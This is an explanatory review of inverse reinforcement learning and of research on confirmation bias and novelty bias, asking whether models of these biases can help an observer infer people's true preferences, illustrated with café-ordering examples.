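# Inferring human preferences from behaviour shaped by confirmation bias and novelty bias

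## Inferring a person's aims from their behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what a person wants from what they do. A woman who orders the same coffee at the same café every morning may like it best of everything on the menu. Or she may show confirmation bias, which means giving more weight to evidence that agrees with a belief or past choice than to evidence against it. She may have tried the tea a few times when she first came, put the good cups down to luck, remembered the bad ones, and since counted every decent coffee as proof that she chose well. Her orders would be the same in either case, but in the second she might enjoy the tea just as much. Another regular orders whatever is new on the board each week. He may really prefer those drinks, or he may show novelty bias, which means giving extra weight, attention or value to what is new, beyond what it is worth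 as a means to other ends.

Anyone who wants to help these two people needs to know which explanation is right, but their orders fit both. A natural proposal is to include the bias in the model of the person, so that the inference can account for it and recover what the person truly wants. Researchers have not settled how far this can work. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI system that adapts to its users could ever distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one by observing only their actions.

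### States, actions and rewards

IRL describes behaviour as a Markov decision process, a model it takes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state is the situation the person is in (at the counter, with ten minutes to spare), and an action is something she can do there (order coffee, order tea). Transition probabilities, p(s′|s,a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, for instance the chance that ordering coffee leads to a well-made cup. The reward function, r(s,a), gives how much action a in state s is worth to the person, and a cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 today if it comes tomorrow and as about 0.35 if it comes in ten days. A policy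 is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

The long-run value of an action, Q(s,a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever it leads to, provided the person acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available to her in each of them. Suppose that switching to tea would lower the coffee drinker's enjoyment by 1 unit on the first morning and raise it by 0.2 units on every later morning. With γ = 0.9 the discounted later gains add up to 1.8, so she should switch. With γ = 0.5 they add up to 0.2, so she should stay with coffee. Her tastes are the same in both cases, so an observer who is wrong about her patience will also infer the wrong tastes from her choice.

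### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning runs from reward to policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem: given optimal behaviour, find the reward function behind it. They worked out exactly which reward functions fit. If a policy takes action 1 in every state, it is optimal when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

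Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities of the two actions. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who keeps to the policy, so the condition means that no other action leads, on average, to a better state than the policy's action does. As described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any policy. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and handled it by choosing, among the reward functions that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. They left suboptimal behaviour by the demonstrator (the person being observed) as a problem for later work.

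Copying behaviour reproduces how an expert acts, while inferring a reward function captures why, a distinction Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) draw in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. The reasons matter once conditions change. If the café runs out of coffee, a reward function over warmth, bitterness and price can help predict what the woman would like instead, which a record of a thousand coffee orders can't do. Inferring rewards also works at scale. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

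### Noisy rationality

Strict optimality is too brittle for people. If the woman orders tea once in an otherwise identical state, no reward function that puts coffee strictly first can explain it. The usual repair is to assume that better actions are more likely, without being certain:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

This model is called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If coffee has a long-run value of 2 and tea a value of 1, she orders each half the time at β = 0, coffee on 73% of mornings at β = 1, and coffee on 95% at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the probability that she orders tea approaches zero.

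The observer uses the formula in reverse to infer values from choices. The logarithm of the odds of coffee over tea equals β times the difference in value. If she orders coffee on nineteen of twenty mornings, this product is about 2.94, so an observer who takes β to be 1 concludes that coffee is worth 2.94 units more to her than tea. This inference is sound if her departures from the best choice are random. But she might enjoy both drinks equally and underrate tea by 2.94 units because she has explained away every good cup. She would still order coffee nineteen times in twenty, so the observer would wrongly infer a strong preference for coffee and grow more confident in it after watching her for another year.

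Economists began studying the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, more than a decade before work on IRL began. As Rawat and Rust show in their survey of both fields, economists derive the same exponential formula from different assumptions. They assume that the person always takes the best option, but that part of her reward changes from morning to morning and only she can see it. She might have a sore throat, for example, or have slept badly. If these hidden shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, her choices look random to an observer in the way the formula describes, and β is the inverse of the spread of the shocks. The occasional tea is then a good decision, whereas under the other interpretation it is a slip. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities, so those probabilities can't show which choices are mistakes, even before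 any bias is considered.

### The planner and its errors

What stands between a reward function and behaviour needs a name of its own. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it the planner: the process, with all its errors, that turns a reward function into a policy. In short,

behaviour = planner(reward)

Noisy rationality is one of many possible planners. The coffee drinker's orders fit a noisily rational planner with a taste for coffee, but they also fit a planner with confirmation bias and no particular taste. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not single out one planner-reward pair.

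A bias can enter the planner at three points. The first is the person's beliefs about the world, because she may plan flawlessly but be wrong about where her actions lead. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers a walker who heads towards a noodle shop that has closed. The walk is evidence that the walker likes noodles only if the walker thinks the shop is open. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates such errors by altering the transition probabilities that the simulated person plans with. Inflating the chance of good outcomes produces an optimist, and making likely outcomes seem even likelier produces someone with an illusion of control. The coffee drinker's low opinion of tea is also an error in beliefs.

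A person may also have correct beliefs but plan badly. Evans and colleagues model people who discount a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the strength of the discounting. Such a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. In their example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and gives in. Although two of three trips ended in doughnuts, their model put a probability of 0.59 on a preference for the café, while a model without this inconsistency favoured a preference for doughnuts. The 0.59 is modest, and it would be higher if the model assumed less random noise at the outset.

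Error can also enter at the last stage, the final choice, when the person knows what is best and does something else. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* that noisy rationality covers only errors of this sort. They showed 18 people animations of an agent collecting keys in a maze to reach one of three gems. In one, the agent uses its key on the first door towards the red gem without having fetched the keys it will need later, and gets stuck. Viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. Under a noisy-rational model, the probability of red fell at that moment and the probability of yellow rose, because yellow was now the only gem within reach. The model doesn't allow for bad planning, so the agent's mistake was treated as evidence of a different goal.

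Novelty bias could enter at any of these points. The man who orders from the board may expect too much of untried drinks, add a bonus to their value as he plans, or notice the new line first. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model attention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, where they infer from simulated drivers' actions which objects those drivers attend to. Chan and colleagues also model loss aversion, by distorting the reward before planning starts, and they note that this is equivalent to planning for a different reward. The bonus for newness is the troublesome case because it works the same way, so a model can represent a bias towards new drinks and a liking for them identically.

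### Which ambiguities do harm

Some gaps in the observer's knowledge don't matter. Adding 100 to the worth of every drink changes neither what the woman orders nor what a friend should bring her. Multiplying every worth by ten doesn't change which drink is best. Armstrong and Mindermann consider both changes unproblematic because neither alters what is optimal. One can also credit the person on entering a state and take back the same amount, after discounting, when she leaves it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, include this among the transformations that leave a noisily rational policy unchanged. By their general test, ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use.

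Whether this ambiguity does harm therefore depends on how the inferred values are used. Suppose the café makes a good coffee 80% of the time, and that tea is always worth 1. Perhaps a good coffee is worth 3 to the woman and a bad one −2, or perhaps they are worth 2.5 and 0. Both average out at 2, so both predict the same orders, and the difference doesn't matter at this café. At a café where only half the coffees are good, the averages become 0.5 and 1.25, so she should order tea in the first case and coffee in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where the transition probabilities differ between the old setting and the new, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any average value in the new.

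Bias adds a further ambiguity, because a woman who always chooses coffee may love it or may have wrongly convinced herself that she dislikes tea. Observing her in more settings may not show which is true, since she may make the same error in all of them. If she would in fact like both drinks equally, a friend who always brings her coffee does no harm until coffee costs more or means a long queue, when the friend spends extra money or time on a preference she does not have.

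Recovering the true reward means finding a reward function whose best actions are also best under the person's true reward function, in every situation where someone will act on the inference. This doesn't require finding the exact numbers. It also differs from predicting behaviour well. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A good predictor can easily foresee the next cigarette and may still be wrong about what the person wants. Success is hard to check in real people because nobody can look up their reward functions, so Chan and colleagues use simulated people, whose true reward is written by the experimenter. For the real coffee drinker, somebody has to decide whether her loyalty is a mistake or part of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a decision a normative assumption and hold that observation alone cannot supply it.

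### The proposal as a chain of premises

A bias-aware model is a model of the demonstrator that explicitly describes a systematic error. The proposal is that an observer can recover the true reward by using such a model with confirmation bias and novelty bias written in. This requires five assumptions to hold.

1. The biases are real, and regular enough for a formula to describe them.
2. Ignoring them misleads. An observer who assumes noisy rationality must end up with a wrong reward function, and not merely a less certain one.
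3. A correct model of the bias repairs the inference. This could fail even with the right model in hand, if the bias wiped out the traces that the reward leaves in behaviour.
4. The observer can find the model from data. Otherwise the repair exists and nobody can carry it out. Rawat and Rust report relatively little work, in economics or in machine learning, on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.
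5. Small errors in the model do little harm. No one will ever have a perfect model of a person, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) stress in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, so the proposal has to survive a model that is only nearly right. They prove that an arbitrarily small error can ruin the inference in contrived cases, and that under certain assumptions the damage stays in proportion to the error.

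## Confirmation bias in beliefs, learning and memory

Including a bias in a model of a person makes sense only if the bias is real and regular enough for a formula to describe. Good evidence suggests that confirmation bias is real. Psychologists have studied it since 1960, and Raymond Nickerson's review *Confirmation bias: a ubiquitous phenomenon in many guises* (1998) gathers examples from medicine, the courts, science and the witch trials. Its regularity is harder to judge because the name covers several habits, and the coffee drinker who has talked herself out of tea may have all of them. People may look mainly for evidence that would support what they already think (selective search), judge supporting evidence more favourably than opposing evidence (biased interpretation), or remember it better (selective recall).

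### Search, interpretation and recall

In the best-known experiment on search, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted, and they announced a rule when they felt sure of it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will tend to try 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, which both fit. Only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, can reveal that the real one is wider. Only six people found the rule without announcing a wrong one first. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one reached no conclusion.

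Wason designed the puzzle so that supporting tests would hardly ever fail, because the true rule included nearly every narrower rule people would think of. If the true rule had been narrower than the guess (even numbers going up by two, but only below 20), testing examples of the guess would soon have exposed the mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people test their ideas with examples that fit them, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so.

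The standard reference on biased interpretation is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two supposed studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. Both groups rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted. Lord and colleagues also reported that each group moved further towards its own side after reading the same mixed evidence. Differences in effort may partly explain these results. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, search harder for ways to refute them, and so judge them weaker.

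Later studies have supported the lopsided ratings more consistently than polarization, the movement of attitudes towards extremes. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and polarization in people's self-reported attitude changes on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs infrequently. They noted that some apparent cases involve people who started with no opinion and formed a moderate one as they read.

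Evidence about memory is less consistent. Pupillo and Bruckner (2023), in *Signed and unsigned effects of prediction error on memory*, describe an experiment in which people see a scene, such as a savanna, and predict whether a household object or a musical instrument will follow. A new object then appears. People later recognise the object better if the outcome was better than they expected, which in a prediction task means that their prediction proved right. In other experiments, any surprise improved memory, whether pleasant or not. Pupillo and Bruckner suggest that confirming outcomes improve memory more when people make choices, and that all surprises improve it equally when people only watch. That would reconcile the results, but they offer it as a proposal for future experiments to test. The experiments also concern what people store in memory, so they can't show that the coffee drinker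 searches hers selectively afterwards.

### Caution, good news and wishful thinking

Someone who discounts a surprising report may just be careful. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks any study has an even chance of being sound or worthless. A sound study gives the right answer, and a worthless one's answer is a coin toss. A study is then three times as likely to report deterrence if deterrence is real (75%) as if it isn't (25%). She now reads one study on each side. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, her odds go from 9 to 1 up to 27 to 1 and back down to 9 to 1. She is still 90% sure, but the chance she gives each study of being sound has gone from 50% to 60% for the one she agrees with and to 7% for the other.

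Her ratings look just like the ones that Lord and colleagues collected, yet she has made no mistake, so lopsided ratings are weak evidence of bias. Polarization is stronger evidence, because a reader like her would not finish the two studies more than 90% sure. The original study reported polarization too, but later researchers found it to be infrequent. Experiments on learning avoid much of the difficulty of interpreting ratings, because the evidence in them is a point won or lost on a screen, with no author to distrust.

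Confirmation bias resembles positivity bias, the tendency to give more weight to good news than to bad. The two are easy to confuse because people usually choose what they expect to be good. If a woman orders coffee and it tastes wonderful, the taste is good news and also confirms her choice. The biases differ in how she would treat news about the tea she didn't order. If a friend's tea is terrible, that is bad news about tea, but it confirms that she chose well. She would give it little weight if she had positivity bias, but a lot if she had confirmation bias.

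Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, whereas confirmation bias can occur without that wish. For example, a man convinced that he is seriously ill may count every ache as proof, even though he dreads being ill. Nickerson similarly distinguished the unwitting selectivity that psychologists usually mean by confirmation bias from a lawyer's deliberate case-building. The distinction is less clear when people want to have been right, whatever they believed. If the coffee drinker enjoys thinking of herself as someone who chooses well, her bias serves something she wants.

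### Misread signals

In *First Impressions Matter* (1999), the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag gave confirmation bias a simple mathematical form. One of two hypotheses is true, say A (the café's coffee is better) or B (its tea is better), and the person starts out undecided. Signals arrive one at a time, and each favours the true hypothesis with probability θ, greater than one half. Once she leans towards A, she reads every signal for A correctly but misreads a signal for B as one for A with probability q. If she leans towards B, she makes the opposite mistake. She doesn't know she does this, so she applies Bayes' rule to the signals as she perceives them.

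Suppose that the tea is in fact better, that 60% of signals favour it, and that the woman leans towards coffee with q = 0.5. The share of signals that she perceives as favouring coffee is

(1 − θ) + θq = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

Most of the evidence favours tea, but she perceives 70% of the signals as favouring coffee. Each signal she perceives as favouring coffee multiplies her odds on coffee by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each one she perceives as favouring tea divides them by 1.5. In a typical run of 20 signals, she counts 14 for coffee and 6 for tea, and the surplus of eight multiplies her odds on coffee by about 26. Someone without the bias would typically count 12 for tea and 8 for coffee, and end up with odds of about 5 to 1 on tea.

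More evidence does not reliably correct her belief. When q is small, the true signals outnumber the misread ones and her belief drifts back towards the truth. The drift reverses when q exceeds 1 − 1/(2θ), which is one in six for θ = 0.6. Rabin and Schrag proved that beyond such a point a person can receive unlimited evidence and still become certain of the wrong hypothesis. With θ = 0.6 and q = 0.5, someone who begins undecided has about a one in three chance of doing so. The first few signals largely determine which hypothesis she comes to believe, so two people with the same bias in the same café can become sure of opposite things.

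The model is useful to an observer trying to infer tastes because it has only one number to estimate, q. It is also crude. In its basic form, q stays the same whether the woman barely leans towards coffee or is almost certain, and she either misreads a signal completely or reads it correctly. People may instead read a signal correctly but give it too little weight. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, found a similar effect. After people had made a choice, they gave more weight to later evidence that agreed with it, much as if they were paying more attention to that evidence.

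### Two learning rates

Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, put the bias into the weights. Their starting point is a common model of learning by trial and error, in which a person keeps an expectation Q for each option and revises it after each outcome R:

new Q = old Q + α (R − old Q)

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error by which the person revises her expectation. An ordinary learner uses the same α for everything. A learner with confirmation bias uses a higher rate, α_CON, for outcomes that support her latest choice, and a lower one, α_DIS, for outcomes that count against it:

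| | Better than expected | Worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Option she chose | α_CON | α_DIS |
| Option she did not choose | α_DIS | α_CON |

Suppose a good cup is worth 1 and a bad one −1, α_CON is 0.3 and α_DIS is 0.1, and the woman expects 0 from both drinks. On Monday she orders coffee, her friend orders tea, and both cups are good. Her expectation rises to 0.3 for coffee and 0.1 for tea. On Tuesday they order the same again and both cups are bad. Her expectation for coffee falls by a tenth of the error of 1.3, to 0.17, and her expectation for tea falls by three tenths of the error of 1.1, to −0.23. She now clearly prefers coffee, although both drinks were good on Monday and bad on Tuesday. An ordinary learner would still expect the same from both.

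Palminteri and colleagues tested the model with pairs of unfamiliar symbols. Each participant made 192 choices between two symbols, winning or losing a point each time, and learned from experience which symbols won more often. In some pairs, both symbols won half the time; in others, one won 75% of the time and the other 25%; in the rest, one won 83% and the other 17% until the two swapped halfway through. In the first experiment, 20 people saw only the outcome of the symbol they had chosen. They learned more from pleasant surprises than from unpleasant ones, which fits positivity bias and confirmation bias equally well.

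The second experiment separated the two by showing another 20 people both the outcome they got and the one they had passed up. The researchers fitted a model with four learning rates, one for each cell of the table above. People learned more from good outcomes than bad ones for the symbol they chose, and more from bad outcomes than good ones for the other symbol. Chance would produce this interaction between surprise and choice about once in a billion experiments, and the same pattern appeared in each type of pair. Pleasant surprises had no greater effect overall.

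They then compared several models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The model with two learning rates, α_CON and α_DIS, scored 155, and the model with four separate rates scored 162. A model with one rate for good surprises and one for bad, which is what positivity bias would require, scored 181, slightly worse than a model with a single rate for all outcomes. A model with perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever their outcomes, scored 165, though later researchers have argued that it is harder to rule out than the difference in scores suggests.

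Fitting two learning rates to someone's choices is useful only if the choices contain enough information to determine them. Palminteri and colleagues checked this by simulating participants with known rates, fitting the model to the simulated choices, and comparing the estimates with the true values. The correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 across the parameters of both experiments, where 1 would be perfect recovery. So if people do learn as the model assumes, a couple of hundred choices are enough to estimate how biased they are, with some error. The simulations can't test whether people learn this way, because the simulated participants were programmed to. They also provide little evidence about recovering wants, because the experimenters knew that each outcome in this task was worth a point won or a point lost.

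People with a stronger fitted bias more often settled on a favourite when both symbols were equally good, and they did worse after the swap, when they needed to notice that their favourite was no longer rewarded. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* (Chierchia, Soukupová and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to 77 people aged 11 to 32, including the adults from the earlier study. The confirmation model fitted older participants better, but this was because they chose less randomly. The size of the bias did not change with age. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review by Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), found the same imbalance between learning rates in many kinds of task and in other species.

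### When the bias appears

In Rabin and Schrag's model the person confirms a belief, whereas in the learning model she confirms her latest choice, whatever she believed when she made it. Suppose the coffee drinker orders tea one morning on a whim. In Rabin and Schrag's model, she still reads the cup as evidence for coffee where she can. In the learning model, with its two learning rates, her bias favours tea that morning, and a good cup will change her mind faster than a good cup at her friend's place would have.

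*We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, describes four experiments by Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues that support the idea that the bias depends on choice. About a hundred people took part, and the experiments mixed free choices with trials in which the computer dictated which symbol to pick. After free choices, people gave more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. After dictated choices, they weighted both equally, although they had still pressed the key and received the points. The bias did not depend on whether rewards were common or rare, or on whether people chose by pressing a key or by holding back. Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When We Aren’t Told What Choices to Make* explains that people also learned more slowly on dictated trials.

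By contrast, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) found a confirmation bias in learning in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*. They had 111 people judge how painful a hot probe on the arm was, how much pain a person in a video was in, or how much effort it took to rotate a shape in the mind. Before each trial, participants saw ten dots that supposedly showed the ratings of ten earlier participants. In fact, the dots were randomly high or low, regardless of what came next. A learner with a single learning rate would eventually expect the same after high dots as after low ones, but participants mostly didn't. The dots' influence faded a little over three days of testing but remained substantial, and people revised their expectations much more after experiences that agreed with the dots than after experiences that contradicted them.

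The participants in this study made no choices. They were confirming an expectation they had picked up from strangers, and half of the time it was an expectation of more pain or effort, which is hard to explain by a preference for good news. Together with Chambon's result, this suggests that making a choice is enough to produce the bias in some settings but not necessary in others. No single formula yet covers both cases, so anyone modelling a person's confirmation bias has to decide whether it follows her choices or her beliefs. That decision affects what the model predicts on mornings when she orders something unusual.

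Yazdanpanah and colleagues also found that the dots changed the experience itself. At the same temperature, people reported more pain after high dots than after low ones. If expectations work like this at the café, tea tastes worse to someone who expects it to, and her low opinion of it is partly accurate. A model that treats her opinion as purely a mistaken belief would infer that she would enjoy tea as soon as she was given a cup, even though she might not.

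People differed consistently across tasks in how strongly the dots affected their expectations. Those who were easily swayed about their own pain were also easily swayed about other people's pain and about mental effort, with correlations between tasks of 0.62 to 0.82. An observer using a bias-aware model could therefore perhaps measure the bias in one setting and use the estimate in another. This may not work for learning rates, which were not stable across the three tasks.

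### Whether the bias is an error

Confirmation bias can help simulated learners earn more. This is a serious challenge to correcting for the bias, which assumes that the person would be better off without it. In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated learners who chose repeatedly between two options and saw both outcomes each time, with each outcome worth 1 or 0. They tried every combination of α_CON and α_DIS from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, in both stable and changing environments. Their benchmark learner averaged all past outcomes, which is the best method when the environment is stable and choices are free of noise. Under those conditions, the benchmark earned about 0.2% more than the best biased learner. When choices were noisy, the biased learner earned 1.6% to 5.5% more than the benchmark, depending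 on the amount of noise.

The advantage comes from exaggerating the difference between options. With options that paid 65% and 35% of the time, an unbiased learner correctly came to value the better one at 0.65. A moderately biased learner overvalued it, at about 0.8, and undervalued the worse one, which made the gap between them wider and harder for noise to overturn. Under the noisy-rational formula with β = 3.3, a learner chooses the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 0.3 and 84% of the time when it is 0.5. When Lefebvre and colleagues simulated the 2017 symbol task, they found that most participants had learning rates close to those that earned the most.

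The danger is that the learner exaggerates in favour of the wrong option. Lefebvre and colleagues worked out when a false belief can sustain itself, in terms of the bias ratio b = α_CON/α_DIS. For a learner who always takes the option that looks better, the critical value is

b = √(odds that the better option pays ÷ odds that the worse option pays)

If the café's tea is good 60% of the time and its coffee 40%, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67 and the critical ratio is 1.5. Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3 for human participants. With that ratio, and cups worth 1 or 0, a woman who starts out on coffee can settle at a value of about 0.67 for coffee and 0.33 for tea, when the true figures are 0.4 and 0.6. She can hold these values for a long time, even though she sees her friend's tea turn out better week after week. A ratio of 3 can sustain the false belief until the options are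 as far apart as 75% and 25%. Random choices and runs of luck may eventually correct her belief. Across many people and many pairs of options, the bias can do more good than harm, even though it occasionally leaves someone stuck with the worse option.

*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, 2024) simulated groups of learners who could see each other's choices and rewards. A moderate bias increased rewards in most conditions, and larger groups could tolerate a stronger one. When the two options were rewarded 90% and 70% of the time, five learners with a bias ratio of 3 chose the better option with an average probability of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for unbiased learners. For two learners with a ratio of 9, the probability was 0.69, compared with 0.85 without the bias, and the pair tended to polarize,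 with one doing well and the other badly. The best ratio for groups of two and five was between 2 and 3, except when rewards were scarce, where a stronger bias did no harm.

These results depend on the learner seeing what reward the other option would have given, but a café customer usually doesn't find out how good the other drink would have been. When only the chosen outcome is visible, learning more from good surprises than from bad ones helps in the same simulations if rewards are rare and hurts if they are common. Human participants show about the same bias whether rewards are rare or common, which fits poorly with the view that evolution has tuned the bias to maximise reward. Lefebvre and colleagues nevertheless think it unlikely that people fail to maximise reward, given the evolutionary pressure to do so. They suspect that the theory of learning from one's own outcomes needs revising,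 perhaps to take account of how confident people are in their choices.

The bias also causes problems when circumstances change, because the same effect that protects a preference from noise slows its correction once it has become wrong. This happened to the strongly biased participants after the symbols swapped. In the simulations, a moderate bias still raised earnings in changing environments as long as choices were noisy, but a ratio of 3 lowered earnings when choices were accurate. Lefebvre and colleagues speculate that the bias suited ancestors who had to decide fast, and suits people less well when they have time to think. The bias hurts a woman ordering tea most when she considers her order carefully and the café has just found a better supplier.

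## Novelty bias in choice, attention and memory

While confirmation bias keeps the coffee drinker with the drink she knows, novelty bias draws a man at the same café to whatever is new on the menu. Novelty bias covers at least three effects: people choose unfamiliar options more often than the likely reward justifies, remember items that stand out, and attend more to news and opinions that are far from what they expected. One person can show some of these effects without the others. For example, the man may remember a bright blue latte for years without wanting another. Anyone modelling his novelty bias has to decide which effect to include and what counts as a new drink.

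### Novelty, surprise, uncertainty and information gain

Novelty depends on how rarely a person has met something. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, define the novelty of a state s as

novelty = −log p(s), with p(s) = (C(s) + 1)/(t + n)

Here C(s) is the number of times the person has encountered s, t is the number of encounters with all states so far, and n is the number of different states. Base-2 logarithms give novelty in bits, so a state that turns up half as often is about one bit more novel.

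Surprise depends on what the person expected at that moment:

surprise = −log p(s′|s,a)

In this formula, p is the person's own estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kitchen whose fridge has been taken away for repair. The kitchen without its fridge is novel to everyone who lives there, but it surprises only those who didn't know the fridge was going. Something familiar can also be surprising, as when someone runs into their usual barista on a beach abroad.

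Uncertainty, in studies of choice, usually means how little the person knows about an option's payoff. Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, measure it by the variance of the person's estimate. After g good cups and b bad ones, this is

uncertainty = (g + 1)(b + 1) / ((g + b + 2)²(g + b + 3))

The formula gives 0.083 for an untried drink and 0.019 after five good cups and five bad ones. The next cup is still as likely to be bad as good, but the man now has a fair idea of the odds.

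Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the person's picture of how the world works. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, compute it from the person's estimates before and after the observation:

information gain = Σ p_before(s′|s,a) log [p_before(s′|s,a) / p_after(s′|s,a)]

The sum runs over everything that might have happened next. If the estimates don't move, the gain is zero, however odd the observation was.

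These quantities behave differently when someone watches random pictures. Suppose the café hangs up a screen that shows one of 50 pictures, picked at random, each time the man looks. He divides his glances equally between the screen and a printed menu that never changes. In the long run each picture makes up 1% of what he sees and the menu makes up 50%, so a picture has a novelty of 6.6 bits and the menu 1 bit. Each picture also surprises him by 5.6 bits, because he can't tell which of the 50 is coming. Neither figure falls towards zero as he keeps watching, but information gain does. If he starts out thinking all the pictures equally likely and revises his estimates by counting, his first glance at the screen gains him about 0.009 bits. Once he has seen each picture 20 times, another glance gains him about 0.00003 bits. By then he is also nearly certain of the odds, but he still can't tell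 which picture will come next.

Researchers in machine learning call this the noisy TV problem, because programs that seek novelty or surprise can get stuck in front of such a screen. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that better training would not always cure it. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, a program must choose permanently between learning whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display that shows random digits and colours by a rule it already knows. A program that maximises surprise always chooses the display, as does one that collects a bonus for rarely seen digits and colours over 64 steps or more. Both programs do exactly what they were designed to do, but neither learns whether the alarm will ring. In the simulations of *From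 Curiosity to Competence* (2025), programs that sought information gain explored more thoroughly than programs that sought novelty. A person who wanted only to learn would do well to follow information gain, so it matters whether people follow that, novelty or surprise.

### Standing out in memory and in the news

People remember an item better if it differs from those around it, which psychologists call the von Restorff effect. *Memory recall in arousing situations* describes an experiment by Fabiani and Donchin, who showed people lists of 20 words in which a few differed in type size or category of meaning. People recalled and recognised the odd words better than the others. This may have little to do with novelty, as people may rehearse odd words for longer or group them together. In *Electrophysiological analysis of the role of novelty in the von Restorff effect*, researchers recorded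 brain responses to odd words and found no sign that the part of the response linked to novelty helped people to recall them. Earlier work had also found that people remember an odd word well when it opens the list, before there is anything for it to differ from. Some other studies found larger responses to the odd words that people later recalled, but only when colour set the words apart and people learned them by rote.

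The broader novelty-encoding hypothesis is that the brain stores new things more readily than familiar ones. Tulving and Kroll tested it by familiarising people with some words, then asking them to learn lists that mixed those words with new ones. *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding* recounts that people later recognised the new words better. Other experiments found the opposite. According to *A predictive account of how novelty influences declarative memory*, people in the original experiment may have come to expect familiar words, so the new ones were surprising as well as novel. In one of the experiments with the opposite result, each face appeared with its own unrelated scene, which gave people no reason to expect a familiar face. If this explanation is right, part of the benefit to memory comes from surprise. *The graded novelty encoding task* nevertheless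 reports that people recognised pictures better the more novel they were, even though they had not been trying to learn them.

These effects are an unreliable basis for modelling what someone will choose. A better memory for odd drinks would affect the man's choices through his beliefs, and could lead him to order them more or less often. If he remembers the one dreadful turmeric latte more vividly than twenty decent new drinks, he may order from the board less often than he should.

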